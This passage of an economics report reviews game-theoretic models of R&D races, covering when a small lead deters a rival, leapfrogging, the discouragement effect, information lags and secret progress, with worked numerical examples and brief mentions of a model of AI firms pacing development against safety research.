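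### When the firms are not identical

Vickers pointed out that Fudenberg and colleagues assume the two firms differ only in when they start. If the firms also value the prize differently, the one that values it more can win from behind, as in a deterministic race. At any date in the example, both firms expect to spend the same amount from then on if both persist, so the firm with the higher expected winnings breaks even first. A follower *L* years behind wins with probability e^(−*L*)/2, so it breaks even first if it values the prize more than 2e^*L* − 1 times as highly as the leader does.

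To overcome a lag of 0.1 year, the follower must value the prize about 21 per cent more than the leader does. If the leader values it at 10 and the follower at 12.2, the follower would be committed first, and the leader never starts. For a lag of one day, a difference of little more than half a per cent is enough. An arbitrarily small lead therefore decides the race only if the firms are almost identical in every other way.

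Firms that differ are also unlikely to know each other's costs and expected profits exactly, as Fudenberg and colleagues acknowledged at the end of their paper. Two of them addressed this in *A Theory of Exit in Duopoly* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1986), which models rival firms deciding when to leave a market. Each firm knows its own costs but not its rival's. The longer the rival stays, the more likely it seems that its costs are low. The contest becomes a war of attrition, in which each firm holds on in the hope that the other will leave first. The firms can no longer use backward induction to work out the outcome before the start, because neither knows which of them would be committed first.

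Proposition 1 also assumes that, although discovery is random, every firm gains exactly one year of experience per year of research. *Dropout Behavior in R&D Races with Learning* (Lippman and McCardle, 1987) makes learning random too. With identical firms, the leader still never drops out, but the follower drops out only once the leader has a significant lead. If the firms value the invention differently, or one is better at research, the leader may drop out instead.

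## What if luck can put the follower in front?

In Proposition 1, a lucky follower can make the discovery but cannot overtake the leader in experience. Fudenberg and colleagues also studied a race in which luck can put the follower ahead. The follower then has a reason to stay in, even if the race cannot profitably support two firms.

Research in the model has two stages. A firm must make a preliminary invention, such as a workable concept, before it can start the second stage, which leads to the patent. Both firms learn immediately when either makes the preliminary invention. The hazard rate rises with experience in the first stage, so the firm that started earlier is ahead, but it is constant in the second. If the follower makes the preliminary invention first, it becomes the favourite. This counts as leapfrogging because the follower has overtaken the leader in expected progress.

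### A breakthrough halfway

Suppose research costs 4 a year in either stage and there is no discounting. The first stage begins with three months of preparation, after which the hazard rate is 1 a year. In the second stage, the hazard rate is 1 a year from the start. A firm working alone expects to spend 1 on preparation and 4 on each of the two breakthroughs, so it expects a profit if the patent is worth more than 9.

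Suppose the patent is worth 11 and one firm starts a day before the other. If both stayed in the race until one of them won, each would lose about 0.5 on average. The follower would stay out of a single-stage race, but it enters this one, and backward induction shows why.

A firm that has made the preliminary invention and has no rival left expects to spend another 4 to win 11, so its position is worth 7. If both firms have made the preliminary invention, each has an even chance of winning and expects to spend 2, so each position is worth 3.5. A firm still in the first stage after its rival has moved on would pay 4 a year for a hazard rate of 1 and a gain of only 3.5, so it quits.

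Whichever firm makes the preliminary invention first therefore faces no competition for the rest of the race, so the first stage becomes a race for a prize of 7. Two firms that are almost level each spend about 3 on average and have an almost even chance of winning, so both make a small profit on average. The leader cannot make the follower drop out, because the follower might get lucky and make the preliminary invention first, and then the leader would drop out.

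The value of the patent determines how long two nearly level firms compete:

- Between 9 and 10, the follower quits at once. The preliminary invention is then worth between 5 and 6, which covers the first-stage costs of one firm but not of two.
- Between 10 and 12, both firms compete until one makes the preliminary invention, and the other then quits.
- Above 12, there is room for two, and both stay until one of them wins the patent.

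Proposition 2 covers any first-stage hazard rate that rises with experience. Let *V* be the value of the patent, *θ* the second-stage hazard rate, *r* the discount rate, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ the yearly costs of the two stages. Being alone in the second stage is worth

*M* = (*θV* − *c*₂) / (*r* + *θ*),

and sharing it with a rival is worth

*W* = (*θV* − *c*₂) / (*r* + 2*θ*).

The outcome depends on whether a firm would ever continue in the first stage after its rival had completed it. A firm never would if the highest possible first-stage hazard rate, multiplied by *W*, is no more than *c*₁. The first stage is then a simple race for a prize of *M*. The follower competes if both firms can profitably race for that prize, and otherwise quits at once.

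If the hazard rate can rise higher than that, a firm with enough experience would keep working on the first stage even after its rival's breakthrough. The leader reaches this level of experience first, and from then on the follower cannot force it out. If the follower still expects a profit from persisting to the end, it stays in the race unless the leader completes the first stage before the follower reaches the same level. If it expects a loss, it quits when the leader reaches that level, having competed until then in the hope of an early breakthrough. If the chance of an early breakthrough was never worth the cost, it quits at the start.

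ε-preemption thus survives only where the chance to leapfrog is not worth paying for. A follower needs more than some chance of winning the patent, since the follower in Proposition 1 had that too. It needs a chance of becoming the favourite.

### Spending more from in front

Firms in that model either spend a fixed sum each year or stop. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985) lets them choose how much to spend. Its race also has two stages, which are equally difficult and memoryless, so a firm is ahead only if it has completed a stage that its rival has not. A firm can raise its hazard rate by spending more, but each further increase costs more than the last. It also pays a fixed cost for as long as it stays in the race.

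Suppose that the prize is worth 10, that a hazard rate of *p* costs 1 + *p*² a year, and that there is no discounting. Solving their equations backwards from the finish gives these results for each firm:

| Position | Hazard rate | Yearly spending | Expected profit from here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in the first stage | 1.95 | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| Leader, in the second stage | 2.13 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| Follower, in the first stage | 1.37 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
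| Both in the second stage | 3.43 | 12.8 | 3.1 |

Each firm works in proportion to what a breakthrough would add to its expected profit. A breakthrough raises the leader's expected profit from 5.7 to 10, a gain of 4.3. The follower's next breakthrough only draws it level, raising its expected profit from 0.4 to 3.1, a gain of 2.7. If the follower does draw level, each firm stands to gain 6.9 from the final discovery, and both spend far more than before.

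The follower has only about a 20 per cent chance of winning. It stays in the race because it can cut its spending to about half the leader's.

The follower's fixed cost limits how far it can cut back. If the fixed cost is 3 a year instead of 1, drawing level is worth about 2.8 to the follower, but a breakthrough costs about 3.5 on average even at the most economical pace. The follower therefore quits. Grossman and Shapiro's general condition also compares the value of drawing level with the lowest average cost of a breakthrough. In their simulations, the follower was most likely to quit when fixed costs were high, the prize was small or the firms were impatient.

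In the example with the higher fixed cost, the remaining firm cuts its spending from 9.6 to 6 a year. It no longer has a rival to beat, and without discounting it has no other reason to hurry. A leader that discounts the future is more likely to speed up after its rival leaves, because the prize is now closer.

Grossman and Shapiro proved that the leader always works harder than the follower and that both speed up if the follower draws level. They could not prove a general rule for how the firms react when one of them first pulls ahead. In most of their simulations, the leader sped up and the follower slowed down. No simulated follower sped up in response to falling behind, although they constructed an example by hand in which one does.

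Increasing dominance is the pattern in which the leader outspends the follower and the gap between them tends to grow. It is a weaker form of preemption. A lead still makes the rival reduce its effort, and can make it stop. But a firm gains a lead only by completing a stage, which takes luck, so a week's head start has no effect.

### A race as a series of battles

The same pattern appears in longer races. In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Harris and Vickers (1987) added luck to the kind of race in which they had earlier found ε-preemption. In their main model, only the gap between the firms matters, as in a tug-of-war. The leader makes more effort than the follower, and both try harder as the gap narrows. In a second model, each firm has its own distance to the finish, and the same results hold under certain conditions.

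A best-of-three contest is a small version of the second model. Two firms fight a series of battles, and the first to win two gets a prize of 64. A firm's chance of winning a battle is its share of the total effort in that battle, so a firm that puts in 3 units of effort against its rival's 9 wins a quarter of the time.

If each firm has won one battle, each spends 16 on the last and has an even chance of winning 64, so its expected profit is 16. One battle earlier, the leader has 48 at stake, because a win brings it 64 and a loss brings it to the tied position, worth 16. The follower has only 16 at stake, because another defeat would leave it with nothing. The leader spends 9 and the follower 3. The follower then has one chance in eight of winning the whole contest, and its expected profit is 1, compared with 43 for the leader. In the opening battle, each spends 10.5.

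Together, the firms spend 41 on average competing for the 64. Economists call this loss of effort after an early win the discouragement effect. It applies to both firms, since the leader can relax when the follower does. Cao (2014), in *Racing under uncertainty*, found a similar effect for a wider range of cost functions and for non-identical firms. *Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (2025) also predicts it in a two-stage bidding contest, where a larger head start lowers the average second bid of both the leader and the follower.

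Whether the gap grows also depends on how much the firms earn during the race. Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993), in *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, studied two firms that compete continuously and whose positions change partly by chance. They found several effects, one of which is that the gap tends to move in the direction that raises the firms' combined payoffs. If two firms earn more in total when one of them dominates, this effect widens the gap, giving the leader an advantage similar to that of Gilbert and Newbery's monopolist.

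Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, traced the discouragement effect to a property they call exchangeability. A contest is exchangeable if the order of past wins and losses doesn't matter. In a longer series, a firm that has won twice and lost once is in the same position whichever battle it lost. A lucky win at the start is therefore worth as much as a recent one, and the leader can keep adding to its advantage.

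They also studied a tug-of-war, in which a firm wins by getting a set number of battles ahead. However large that number is, a firm with a big enough lead is almost certain to win, even with many battles still to go. By then the follower has in effect given up, although no single day's lead made it do so.

If the prize instead goes to the first firm to win a set number of battles in a row, one defeat wipes out the leader's whole run. As the required run gets longer, the chance that a firm with any given number of consecutive wins takes the prize approaches one half, and total effort approaches the prize's full value. Total effort also approaches that value in a tug-of-war that may return to the starting position after any battle, if the required margin is large. Deng and colleagues proved that two evenly matched players spend almost the full value of the prize if, and only if, whoever is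 ahead will almost certainly lose the lead before the end. This suggests that the size of a lead matters less than how long it can be expected to last. A lead would discourage a rival much less in a field where a new technique can make old results worthless than in one where results accumulate.

### Prizes along the way

In the best-of-three contest above, a firm could win a battle with less effort than its rival. *Multi-battle contests* (Konrad and Kovenock, 2006) removes this kind of luck. The firm that makes the greater effort always wins the battle, and neither firm can recover its effort. Each battle is then like the single round of bidding described earlier, and the only uncertainty comes from the firms' mixed strategies.

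If the prize is 64 and the battles themselves bring no gain, a firm quits after one defeat. If it drew level, the two firms would bid as equals in the last battle, and each would break even on average. Drawing level is therefore worth nothing, so the follower won't spend anything to do it. The firms spend only in the opening battle, and its winner then collects the prize unopposed. A one-battle lead therefore has the same effect as an arbitrarily small lead in a deterministic race.

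Now suppose that the winner of each battle also receives 16 on the spot. In research, this could be a discovery that lowers the firm's costs in another line of business. The follower now has something to fight for even if it expects to lose the race, and it never gives up entirely. But its chance of winning the next battle varies with the gap in an unexpected way:

| Follower's deficit | Its chance of winning the next battle | Average total effort in that battle |
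|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 80 |
| One battle | 10% | 9.6 |
| Two or more | 50% | 16 |

When the firms are level, each fights for both the 64 and the 16. When the follower is one behind, it fights only for the 16, because a win would bring it to a tie, where it could expect only to break even. The leader fights for the full 80, because in a tie it would lose the whole 64 it is otherwise assured of. The follower usually loses this battle. When the follower is two or more behind, the next battle cannot produce a tie or change either firm's prospects in the race as a whole, so they fight as equals for the 16.

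A follower that has lost the first two battles of a best-of-five contest therefore has one chance in two of winning the third. If it wins, it has one chance in ten of winning the fourth and then one in two of winning the fifth, so its overall chance of winning the contest is 2.5 per cent. Without the smaller prizes, it would have no chance. With them, the leader keeps most of its advantage but has to keep competing. Konrad and Kovenock conclude that a lead can end a race only if there are no prizes to win along the way.

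### Knowledge that goes on working

In all of these contests, the leader works at least as hard as the follower while there is still something to gain from the race itself. Doraszelski found the opposite, catch-up behaviour, in the model whose results the previous section described. He assumed a different link between past research and discovery. If a firm does research at rate *u* and has accumulated knowledge *z*, its hazard rate is

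*h* = *λu* + *γz*^*ψ*.

Here *λ* measures how much current research contributes to discovery, and *γ* measures how much past research does. If *γ* is zero, the race is memoryless. The exponent *ψ* determines whether each extra unit of knowledge adds the same amount (*ψ* = 1), less (*ψ* < 1) or more (*ψ* > 1). Knowledge grows at the rate *u* − *δz*, where *δ* is the fraction lost each year as staff leave or forget.

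The two terms are added together, so old research can produce the discovery even if the firm does nothing new. In one of Doraszelski's examples, a firm looks for a discovery by growing bacterial cultures. A culture started last month may succeed next month, whatever the firm does today, so a firm with many cultures already growing has less need to start new ones. He calls this the pure knowledge effect.

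The effect is easier to see in the rule for how much research a firm should do. It should expand its research until the cost of a little more equals

*λ*(*P* − *V*) + ∂*V*/∂*z*,

where *P* is the prize, *V* is the firm's expected profit from the race as it stands, and ∂*V*/∂*z* is the value of a little more knowledge. Suppose that the prize is worth 10, the leader's position is worth 6 and the follower's is worth 1. A discovery today would add 4 to the leader's position and 9 to the follower's. In Grossman and Shapiro's race, the follower had less to gain than the leader, because its next breakthrough would only have drawn it level. In Doraszelski's, any discovery wins the whole prize.

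The knowledge term can reinforce this or work against it. When the hazard rate rises in proportion to knowledge, the follower always works harder, as the previous section showed. When it rises with the square of knowledge, each addition is worth more to a firm that already knows a lot, which gives the leader a reason to continue. In one such simulation, a follower that started with no knowledge spent less than the leader at first and outspent it only after building up some knowledge. With the squared form, the follower outspent the leader everywhere in only 13 per cent of the cases Doraszelski computed. The gap in knowledge narrowed everywhere in 68 per cent of them, partly because a firm with more knowledge also loses more of it each year.

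A follower in this model may spend more as its rival pulls further ahead. The leader's growing knowledge means that the race will probably end soon, so the follower expects to pay for the extra effort for only a short time. If the hazard rate rises in proportion to knowledge, then for a given total amount of knowledge, the two firms' combined spending is highest when they hold unequal shares of it.

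These results depend on adding the terms for current and past research. With enough knowledge, a firm could stop all research and still be confident of winning, which would be unusual in most laboratories. Doraszelski suggests that multiplying the two terms might be more realistic in some cases, since past research would then lead to a discovery only if the firm kept working. The leader would get more out of each day's effort than the follower, and he expects that this would shift the pattern back towards increasing dominance. Which pattern holds therefore depends on how likely a firm's past work is to produce the discovery after the firm stops adding to it.

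A leader may also hold back for reasons unrelated to winning. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms develop a technology that is dangerous if it gets too far ahead of safety research. In some equilibria, the leader pauses or keeps to the pace of safety research, and the follower develops at full speed until it catches up. But if safety research is very far behind, the leader never slows down.

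### Gambling from behind

In the models so far, a firm could choose how much research to do but not how risky to make it. *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) lets firms choose the risk. Two firms pay the same yearly cost for as long as they stay in the race. With a safe approach, a firm makes exactly one year's progress per year. With a risky one, its progress varies at random and may be faster or slower on average. In the basic model, only the firm in front can make the discovery, at a constant hazard rate, and a firm that drops out cannot return.

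If both firms used the safe approach, the gap would never change and the follower would quit at once. A risky approach gives the follower a chance to get in front, and it can limit its losses by quitting if the approach goes badly. It therefore takes the risk even if the risky approach is worse on average, and drops out only when the gap reaches a certain size.

Suppose the prize is worth 14, research costs 4 a year, the leader's hazard rate is 1 a year, there is no discounting, and the two approaches bring equal progress on average. Under Liu's equations, the follower quits when it is behind by about 0.93 times the standard deviation of a year's risky progress. If that standard deviation is half a year, the follower stays until it is about five and a half months behind. If it is a tenth of a year, the follower quits at about five weeks, and if it is a hundredth, at about three and a half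 days. As the risk shrinks to zero, so does the largest gap at which the follower will compete, and the outcome becomes ε-preemption.

The leader sticks to the safe approach if the risky one is no better on average, and takes the risky one throughout if it is much better. If the risky approach is only somewhat better, the leader plays safe while the follower is close and gambles when the follower is nearly ready to quit, because a little good luck at that point would end the race, while a setback would still leave the leader well in front. In the example, with a standard deviation of half a year, the leader switches in this way when the risky approach brings up to about 22 per cent more progress on average.

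A larger prize or a lower yearly cost makes the follower stay longer. Raising the leader's hazard rate makes taking the lead more valuable but leaves the follower less time to do it, so the follower stays longest at some intermediate rate.

In *Two Ways to the Top* (Andrews 2016), a follower also tries something unconventional, but here it does so when it is far behind. Firms compete to make successive improvements to a product, and one success takes the follower past the leader, however large the gap. The standard approach becomes more expensive the further a firm falls behind, because the firm has more to learn before it can improve on the best product. A "crazy" approach is less likely to succeed, but its cost doesn't depend on the gap, so the follower switches to it once the gap is large enough.

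Andrews's example is the search for materials that conduct electricity without resistance at higher temperatures. In the mid-1980s, most specialists expected to find them among organic compounds. Two scientists at an IBM laboratory in Zurich, who were not experts in those compounds, tried a different class of materials, the perovskites, and far exceeded the previous record. Catching up with the specialists would have taken them years, so they gave up comparatively little by trying an unlikely idea.

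Once a follower has switched to the unconventional approach, its effort no longer depends on the gap, so the leader cannot discourage it by pulling further ahead. But if that approach becomes cheaper, a firm loses less by falling behind and gains less from a long lead. Both firms therefore work less hard when the gap is small, even though neither would give up after falling behind.

| Model | Source of uncertainty | What the follower does |
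|---|---|---|
| Fudenberg and colleagues, two stages | Date of each breakthrough | Quits at once, competes for a limited time or stays, depending on the value of the breakthrough and the cost |
| Grossman and Shapiro | Date of each breakthrough, with variable effort | Spends less than the leader and quits if fixed costs are high |
| Harris and Vickers | Chance progress, with variable effort | Makes less effort than the leader, and less still as the gap grows |
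| Deng and colleagues, consecutive wins | Outcome of each battle | Keeps competing, because one win wipes out the leader's run |
| Konrad and Kovenock | The firms' own randomly chosen efforts | Gives up after falling behind if equally matched, unless there are prizes along the way |
| Doraszelski | Date of discovery, which past research can bring forward | Eventually spends more than the leader |
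| Liu | Date of discovery and the results of risky research | Gambles while it is close and quits if it falls too far behind |
| Andrews | Date of each improvement | Switches to an unconventional approach when it is far behind |

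## What if rivals see each other's progress late?

A threat to speed up deters a follower only if the leader would notice the follower's move in time. In Osborne's race, the leader can safely take single steps because it sees each of its rival's moves before making its next one. Real firms may learn of their rivals' progress much later. The last of Fudenberg and colleagues' three models removes chance from the research and instead delays the news of each firm's progress. A follower can then close a small gap before the leader responds, so the smallest lead is no longer enough to decide the race.

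In this model, each firm eventually learns exactly what its rival has done, but only after a delay. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) instead studies races in which a firm never observes its rival's progress. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm learns after a delay that a rival has stopped.

### Moving without seeing

Two identical firms must each cover a known number of steps. In every period, a firm can stand still at no cost, take one step for *c*₁, or take two for *c*₂. The firms choose simultaneously, and each sees the other's choice only when the next period begins. The length of a period is therefore the information lag, the time before a firm learns what its rival has done.

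As in Osborne's race, a double step (sprinting) costs more than two single steps (coasting). If both firms reach the finish in the same period, the one with more total experience wins, and if their experience is equal, each has an even chance. A firm one step from the finish may have a reason to sprint, because the extra step beats a rival that arrives at the same time.

Proposition 3 describes what the firms do in any subgame-perfect equilibrium:

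- If the follower is two or more steps behind, it quits, and the leader coasts to the finish.
- If the follower is one step behind and the finish is not too far away, both firms randomise. The follower either quits or sprints, and the leader either coasts or sprints.
- If the firms are level, both sprint when the finish is near enough. Farther out, they randomise.

Level firms are "near enough" to the finish if both could sprint all the way for an even chance of the prize and still expect a profit. Suppose the prize is worth 100, a single step costs 5 and a double step, or sprint, costs 12. An even chance of the prize is then worth 50. Four sprints cost 48 and five cost 60, so level firms sprint when they are eight or fewer steps from the finish.

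### Why neither firm can be predictable

The simplest contest between a leader and a follower comes in the last period, when the leader has one step to go and the follower has two. The follower has to sprint or quit, because a single step would leave it short of the line while the leader finished. The leader never stands still, since it can make sure of 88 by sprinting. That leaves four possible outcomes, with the leader's profit first in each cell:

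| | Follower quits | Follower sprints |
|---|---|---|
| Leader coasts | 95, 0 | 45, 38 |
| Leader sprints | 88, 0 | 88, −12 |

If the leader were sure that the follower would quit, it would coast and save 7. But if the follower were sure that the leader would coast, it would sprint, draw level at the finish and make 38 on average. The leader would then do better to sprint too, in which case the follower would spend 12 and win nothing. The follower would therefore quit, and the leader would go back to coasting. Whatever either firm was certain to do, the other's best reply would give it a reason to change.

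The only stable outcome is a mixed strategy for each firm, and indifference determines the probabilities. A firm will choose at random between two actions only if both are equally good for it. Let *p* be the chance that the leader coasts. Sprinting then brings the follower 50*p* − 12 on average, and quitting brings it nothing. The two are equal when

*p* = 12/50 = 0.24.

Let *q* be the chance that the follower quits. The leader makes 88 for certain if it sprints. If it coasts, it makes 95*q* + 45(1 − *q*), or 45 + 50*q*. These are equal when

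*q* = 43/50 = 0.86.

The leader's position is therefore worth 88. The follower's is worth 0, because quitting is one of the things it is willing to do.

The follower sprints while the leader coasts in about 3.4 per cent of cases and wins half of those, so its chance of winning is under 2 per cent. It still sometimes competes, whereas the follower in Proposition 1 stayed out with a 45 per cent chance of winning. The follower in Proposition 1 could never draw level in experience, but this one can if it correctly guesses the leader's unseen choice.

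If the leader could see the follower quit before making its own move, it would coast and make 95. The delay reduces its profit by 7. About 5.3 of this is spending on extra sprints, and the other 1.7 comes from occasionally losing the prize. The follower gains none of the 7, because on average it spends as much as it wins.

### How far back the contest reaches

The same reasoning applies farther from the finish, but drawing level becomes less valuable because the firms then have to sprint against each other for longer. Two level firms with one or two steps left each expect to make 38. With three or four left they expect 26, with five or six 14, and with seven or eight only 2. Working backwards through the equations gives the following results for a follower one step behind:

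| Leader's steps to go | Value to the follower of drawing level | Chance that the leader coasts | Chance that the follower quits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 24% | 86% |
| 2 or 3 | 38 | 32% | 96% |
| 4 or 5 | 26 | 46% | 96% |
| 6 or 7 | 14 | 86% | 96–97% |
| 8 | 2 | 100% | 100% |

The leader coasts more often at longer distances because the follower has less to gain from drawing level. When drawing level is worth only 14 and costs 12, the follower will try only if the leader is very likely to coast. With eight or more steps to go, drawing level is worth less than the sprint costs, so the follower is certain to quit. A one-step lead then ends the race, even with delayed news.

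A follower two steps behind quits at any distance from the finish. Even if it sprinted while the leader coasted, it would spend 12 and still be one step behind, where it could expect only to break even from then on.

Here a firm can move at most two steps a period. Near the finish, this limit leaves level firms with some expected profit, so a follower one step behind can have more to gain than in Konrad and Kovenock's contest without smaller prizes, where level firms could bid as much as they liked and drawing level was worth nothing.

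In the example, the follower can draw level with the leader but never passes it, although Fudenberg and colleagues describe the follower as able to "sneak up on and eventually pass" the leader. If the follower draws level, both firms sprint to the finish and each has an even chance of winning. The prospect of a tie is enough to keep the follower in the race, so the information lag can produce competition without leapfrogging.

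### The fight for the first lead

The firms spend the most when they are level. Suppose both have eight steps to go. A firm that coasted while the other sprinted would fall a step behind, and its position would be worth nothing. So both sprint for four periods, spend 48 each, and finish at the same time. Together they spend 96 on a prize of 100. A firm working alone would spend 40 and take eight periods.

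With more than eight steps to go, at least one firm must sometimes hold back, because if both always sprinted to the end, each would lose money on average. In the example, both sometimes hold back. When both have ten steps left, the equations imply that each sprints with a probability of about 83 per cent, coasts with 8 per cent and stands still with 9 per cent. A firm gains nothing by standing still, because either its rival moves ahead or they face the same choice again. Since a firm randomises only between equally good actions, it must also gain nothing on average by coasting or sprinting.

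In about 30 per cent of cases, one firm gets ahead in the first period. The other quits at once, and the leader finishes at a slower pace. In most of the remaining cases, both firms sprint, draw level at eight steps, and keep sprinting until the end. Each spends 60, so together they spend 120 on a prize of 100. Averaged over all possible outcomes, the firms' combined spending is exactly 100, which leaves them no expected profit.

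Neither firm would have agreed at the start to spend 60 for an even chance of winning 100. Each ends up spending that much because, with eight steps left, it expects a small profit from continuing, whatever it has lost so far. Konrad and Kovenock find the same effect in a long series of battles between two players. Their total spending can't exceed the prize on average, but in a particular contest it can exceed the prize by a factor proportional to the maximum number of battles.

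If one of the firms starts a single step further back, so that the leader has ten steps to go and the follower eleven, the follower quits immediately. The leader takes ten single steps, spends 50 and keeps 50. This one-step gap halves total research spending and raises expected profit from zero to 50, but the invention takes ten periods to arrive instead of the five that two sprinting firms would have needed.

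Long, level races do not always eliminate all profit. If a single step cost less than 2 in the example, a firm could afford to coast once and then sprint the last eight steps against a level rival. Fudenberg and colleagues show in an appendix that there may then be several equilibria, including some in which one of two level firms expects a profit. In all of them, the follower still expects no profit and quits when it is two steps behind.

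### What a larger prize does

Raising the prize makes level firms willing to sprint from farther away. If the prize doubles to 200, an even chance of winning it is worth 100, which covers eight sprints instead of four. Two level firms then sprint from as far as sixteen steps away. A follower one step behind might compete when the leader has up to fifteen steps to go, up from seven. When the leader is twelve steps from the finish and the follower thirteen, the firms don't compete for a prize of 100, but with a prize of 200 the leader has to sprint more than half the time to protect its lead.

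However large the prize, a two-step lead still decides the race, because the follower cannot close the gap in one period and being one step behind is worth nothing.

Fudenberg and colleagues conclude that a more generous patent does harm in this model unless the earlier invention is worth the additional cost. Two firms that are level duplicate each other's work. With eight steps left, they spend 56 more than a lone firm would, and the invention arrives only four periods sooner. A longer patent life would make them duplicate work over more of the race.

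They also state that a larger prize makes both firms try harder when they are one step apart. This is true of the leader, but their own indifference equation gives the opposite result for the follower. In the last-period example, doubling the prize cuts the leader's chance of coasting from 24 to 12 per cent, because a tie is now worth 100 to the follower and the leader must guard against it more often. The follower's chance of quitting rises from 86 to 93 per cent, because the leader now has more to lose if the follower catches it coasting, so a smaller risk of a sprint is enough to stop it coasting. The chance that the follower draws level falls from 3.4 to 0.8 per cent. A larger prize therefore brings followers into contests they would otherwise have abandoned, but makes them less likely to fight in contests where they were already willing to.

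### Shortening the lag

Fudenberg and colleagues isolate the effect of the delay by halving the period and leaving the research unchanged. In each half-period, a firm can take half a step for *c*₁/2 or a whole step for *c*₂/2. Its two speeds and the cost of covering a given distance at each speed stay the same. The only difference is that the firms see each other's progress twice as often.

In the example, firms that are level still sprint over the last eight steps. Those steps are now sixteen half-steps, and the eight sprints still cost 6 each, or 48 in total. But the follower competes only if it is at most half a step behind, because that is the most it can make up before the leader finds out.

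In the earlier case, the leader is one step from the finish and the follower is two. The gap is now two half-steps, so the follower quits for certain. The leader finishes without competition and makes 95, compared with 88 under the longer lag. Halving the period again also halves the largest gap at which a follower will compete. As the lag shrinks to zero, so does that gap, and the outcome becomes ε-preemption.

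The rule is easier to apply in calendar time. A sprinting follower gains one step per period on a coasting leader, and the leader covers one step per period at its ordinary pace. So the longest head start a follower will contest equals the information lag. If firms learn of each other's progress once a week, the week's head start in the report's opening example is one step, and the follower may still compete near the finish. If they learn twice a week, the same head start is two steps, and the follower quits.

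This equality depends on sprinting being exactly twice as fast as coasting. A firm that could go three times as fast as coasting would make up a two-week lag in one week. The limit also depends on the firms' top speed staying fixed as the period shrinks. If a firm could still take two steps in half the time, more frequent news would not stop it from closing the same gap unseen.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* makes a similar calculation for two AI firms that can see each other's capabilities only after deployment. If one firm keeps to a safe pace *g*, measured as a fraction of full speed, and the other secretly goes at full speed, the second gains a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* during a lag of *L*. With a safe pace of 60 per cent and a lag of six months, it would gain a lead of 2.4 months' worth of full-speed development before its rival saw anything.

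Shortening the lag reduces the lead a firm needs to prevent a fight, but it does not help firms that are exactly level. They still fight over the last eight steps, and in a longer race they still spend the whole prize on average. As the lag approaches zero, even a tiny lead is enough to produce an uncontested monopoly, while exactly level firms still have the most wasteful race in the model.

### The same limit with alternating moves

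Harris and Vickers reached ε-preemption in a different kind of race, where firms take turns and each sees the other's last move. If the two firms in the example took turns, a leader with two steps to go would be safe from a follower with three. Even if the leader coasted and the follower sprinted, leaving both one step from the finish, the leader would move next and win. With simultaneous moves, the same choices produce a tie worth 38 to each firm, so the follower has a chance when the firms see each other's progress late.

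As turns become short, the trigger zones in the alternating race disappear. Vickers likened this to the other model, where the follower is certain to exit as the lag shrinks. In both cases, the leader becomes able to respond before its rival has made much progress. The agreement matters because each model has an unrealistic feature that the other lacks. The alternating race makes firms take turns, and the other model restricts them to two speeds.

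Vickers preferred the alternating version partly because its firms can differ in more than position. He and Harris had looked for an equilibrium with simultaneous moves in their more general race but could not find the mixed strategies it would need. Limiting firms to zero, one or two steps makes the problem solvable.

He also argued that when both firms are active in the model with a lag, this comes from the use of mixed strategies and not from "any basic economic reason". That is too dismissive. When the firms are level near the finish, both sprint with certainty, because neither can wait to see what the other does and the one that held back would lose its share of the prize. When they are one step apart, they do randomise, but only because each has to act before it knows the other's choice. That is an economic condition, and it holds wherever research decisions take time to become visible.

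### When the follower's position is worth something

A follower in this model never expects a profit, however long the lag. Fudenberg and colleagues thought this was important but did not insist on it, warning that the follower's position would be worth something if discovery were uncertain enough and the lag long enough.

Their argument starts from the extreme case, in which firms learn nothing about each other until the race is over. A firm then cannot respond to its rival, so each chooses a research plan and follows it. Lee and Wilde's memoryless race works this way, and two equal firms in it can both expect a profit. Giving one of them slightly more experience would reduce the other's profit but need not eliminate it. The leader couldn't use its small advantage to deter the follower, because it would not see the follower's research in time to respond.

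This argument requires both long lags and uncertainty. In the deterministic version, a long lag lets the follower compete from farther behind, but the leader's random sprints still eliminate the follower's expected profit. For uncertainty with a short lag, Fudenberg and colleagues say that random discovery would not change their main results, and that ε-preemption would return if the leader could monitor the follower perfectly. They do not prove this for the model with variable effort, and Doraszelski's later simulations are evidence against it as a general claim, since his firms observe each other without delay and the follower still keeps competing.

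## What if progress is secret, or revealed by choice?

A lead deters only a rival that knows about it. In the model with an information lag, each firm eventually learns the other's exact position. Many real firms learn nothing about a rival's progress until a patent or product appears. A firm may fall behind without knowing it, as *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (2022) points out, and it may also not notice that a rival has dropped out.

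According to Fudenberg and colleagues, ε-preemption requires only that the leader can ensure it remains the favourite at every stage. This condition is enough when both firms can see which of them is the favourite, but if they can't, each has to act on a guess.

### How sure must a firm be that it is behind?

In the example from the start of the report, the prize is 100, research costs 60, progress is deterministic, and one firm is a week ahead. If neither firm learns anything about the other until one of them finishes, the firm that comes second will have spent almost the whole 60 for nothing. A firm that thinks it will lose with probability *p* can expect to make 100(1 − *p*) − 60 by staying in, so it should quit if *p* is more than 40 per cent.

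In general, the threshold is 1 − *K*/*V*, where *K* is the remaining cost and *V* is the prize. It rises as the firm does the work. Once half the research is done, the firm has 30 left to spend and should quit only if it is more than 70 per cent sure of losing.

Suppose each firm knows that one of them has a week's lead, but not which, and must decide at the start whether to enter without seeing the other's decision. If both were certain to enter, each would have a 50 per cent chance of losing, which is too high to break even. If one were certain to stay out, the other would enter. In the symmetric equilibrium, each enters with a probability of 80 per cent, which makes an entrant's chance of losing exactly 40 per cent. Both firms then do all the research in 64 per cent of cases, one does it alone in 32 per cent, and neither does it in the remaining 4 per cent. Both firms only break even on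 average, whereas a visible lead would have given the leader an uncontested profit of 40.

The same calculation applies when a follower knows that it is behind but not whether the leader can afford to finish. A follower that must commit the whole 60 in advance should enter only if the leader is less than 40 per cent likely to stay. If it can instead watch the leader and stop at any time, it risks much less, which is why doubt about a rival's costs led to a war of attrition in Fudenberg and Tirole's model.

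Hidden costs also matter when firms decide how soon to invest. *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2013) describes a model by Lambrecht and Perraudin in which each firm knows its own investment cost but not its rival's. Waiting lets a firm learn more about the project's return, but a rival with lower costs may invest first.

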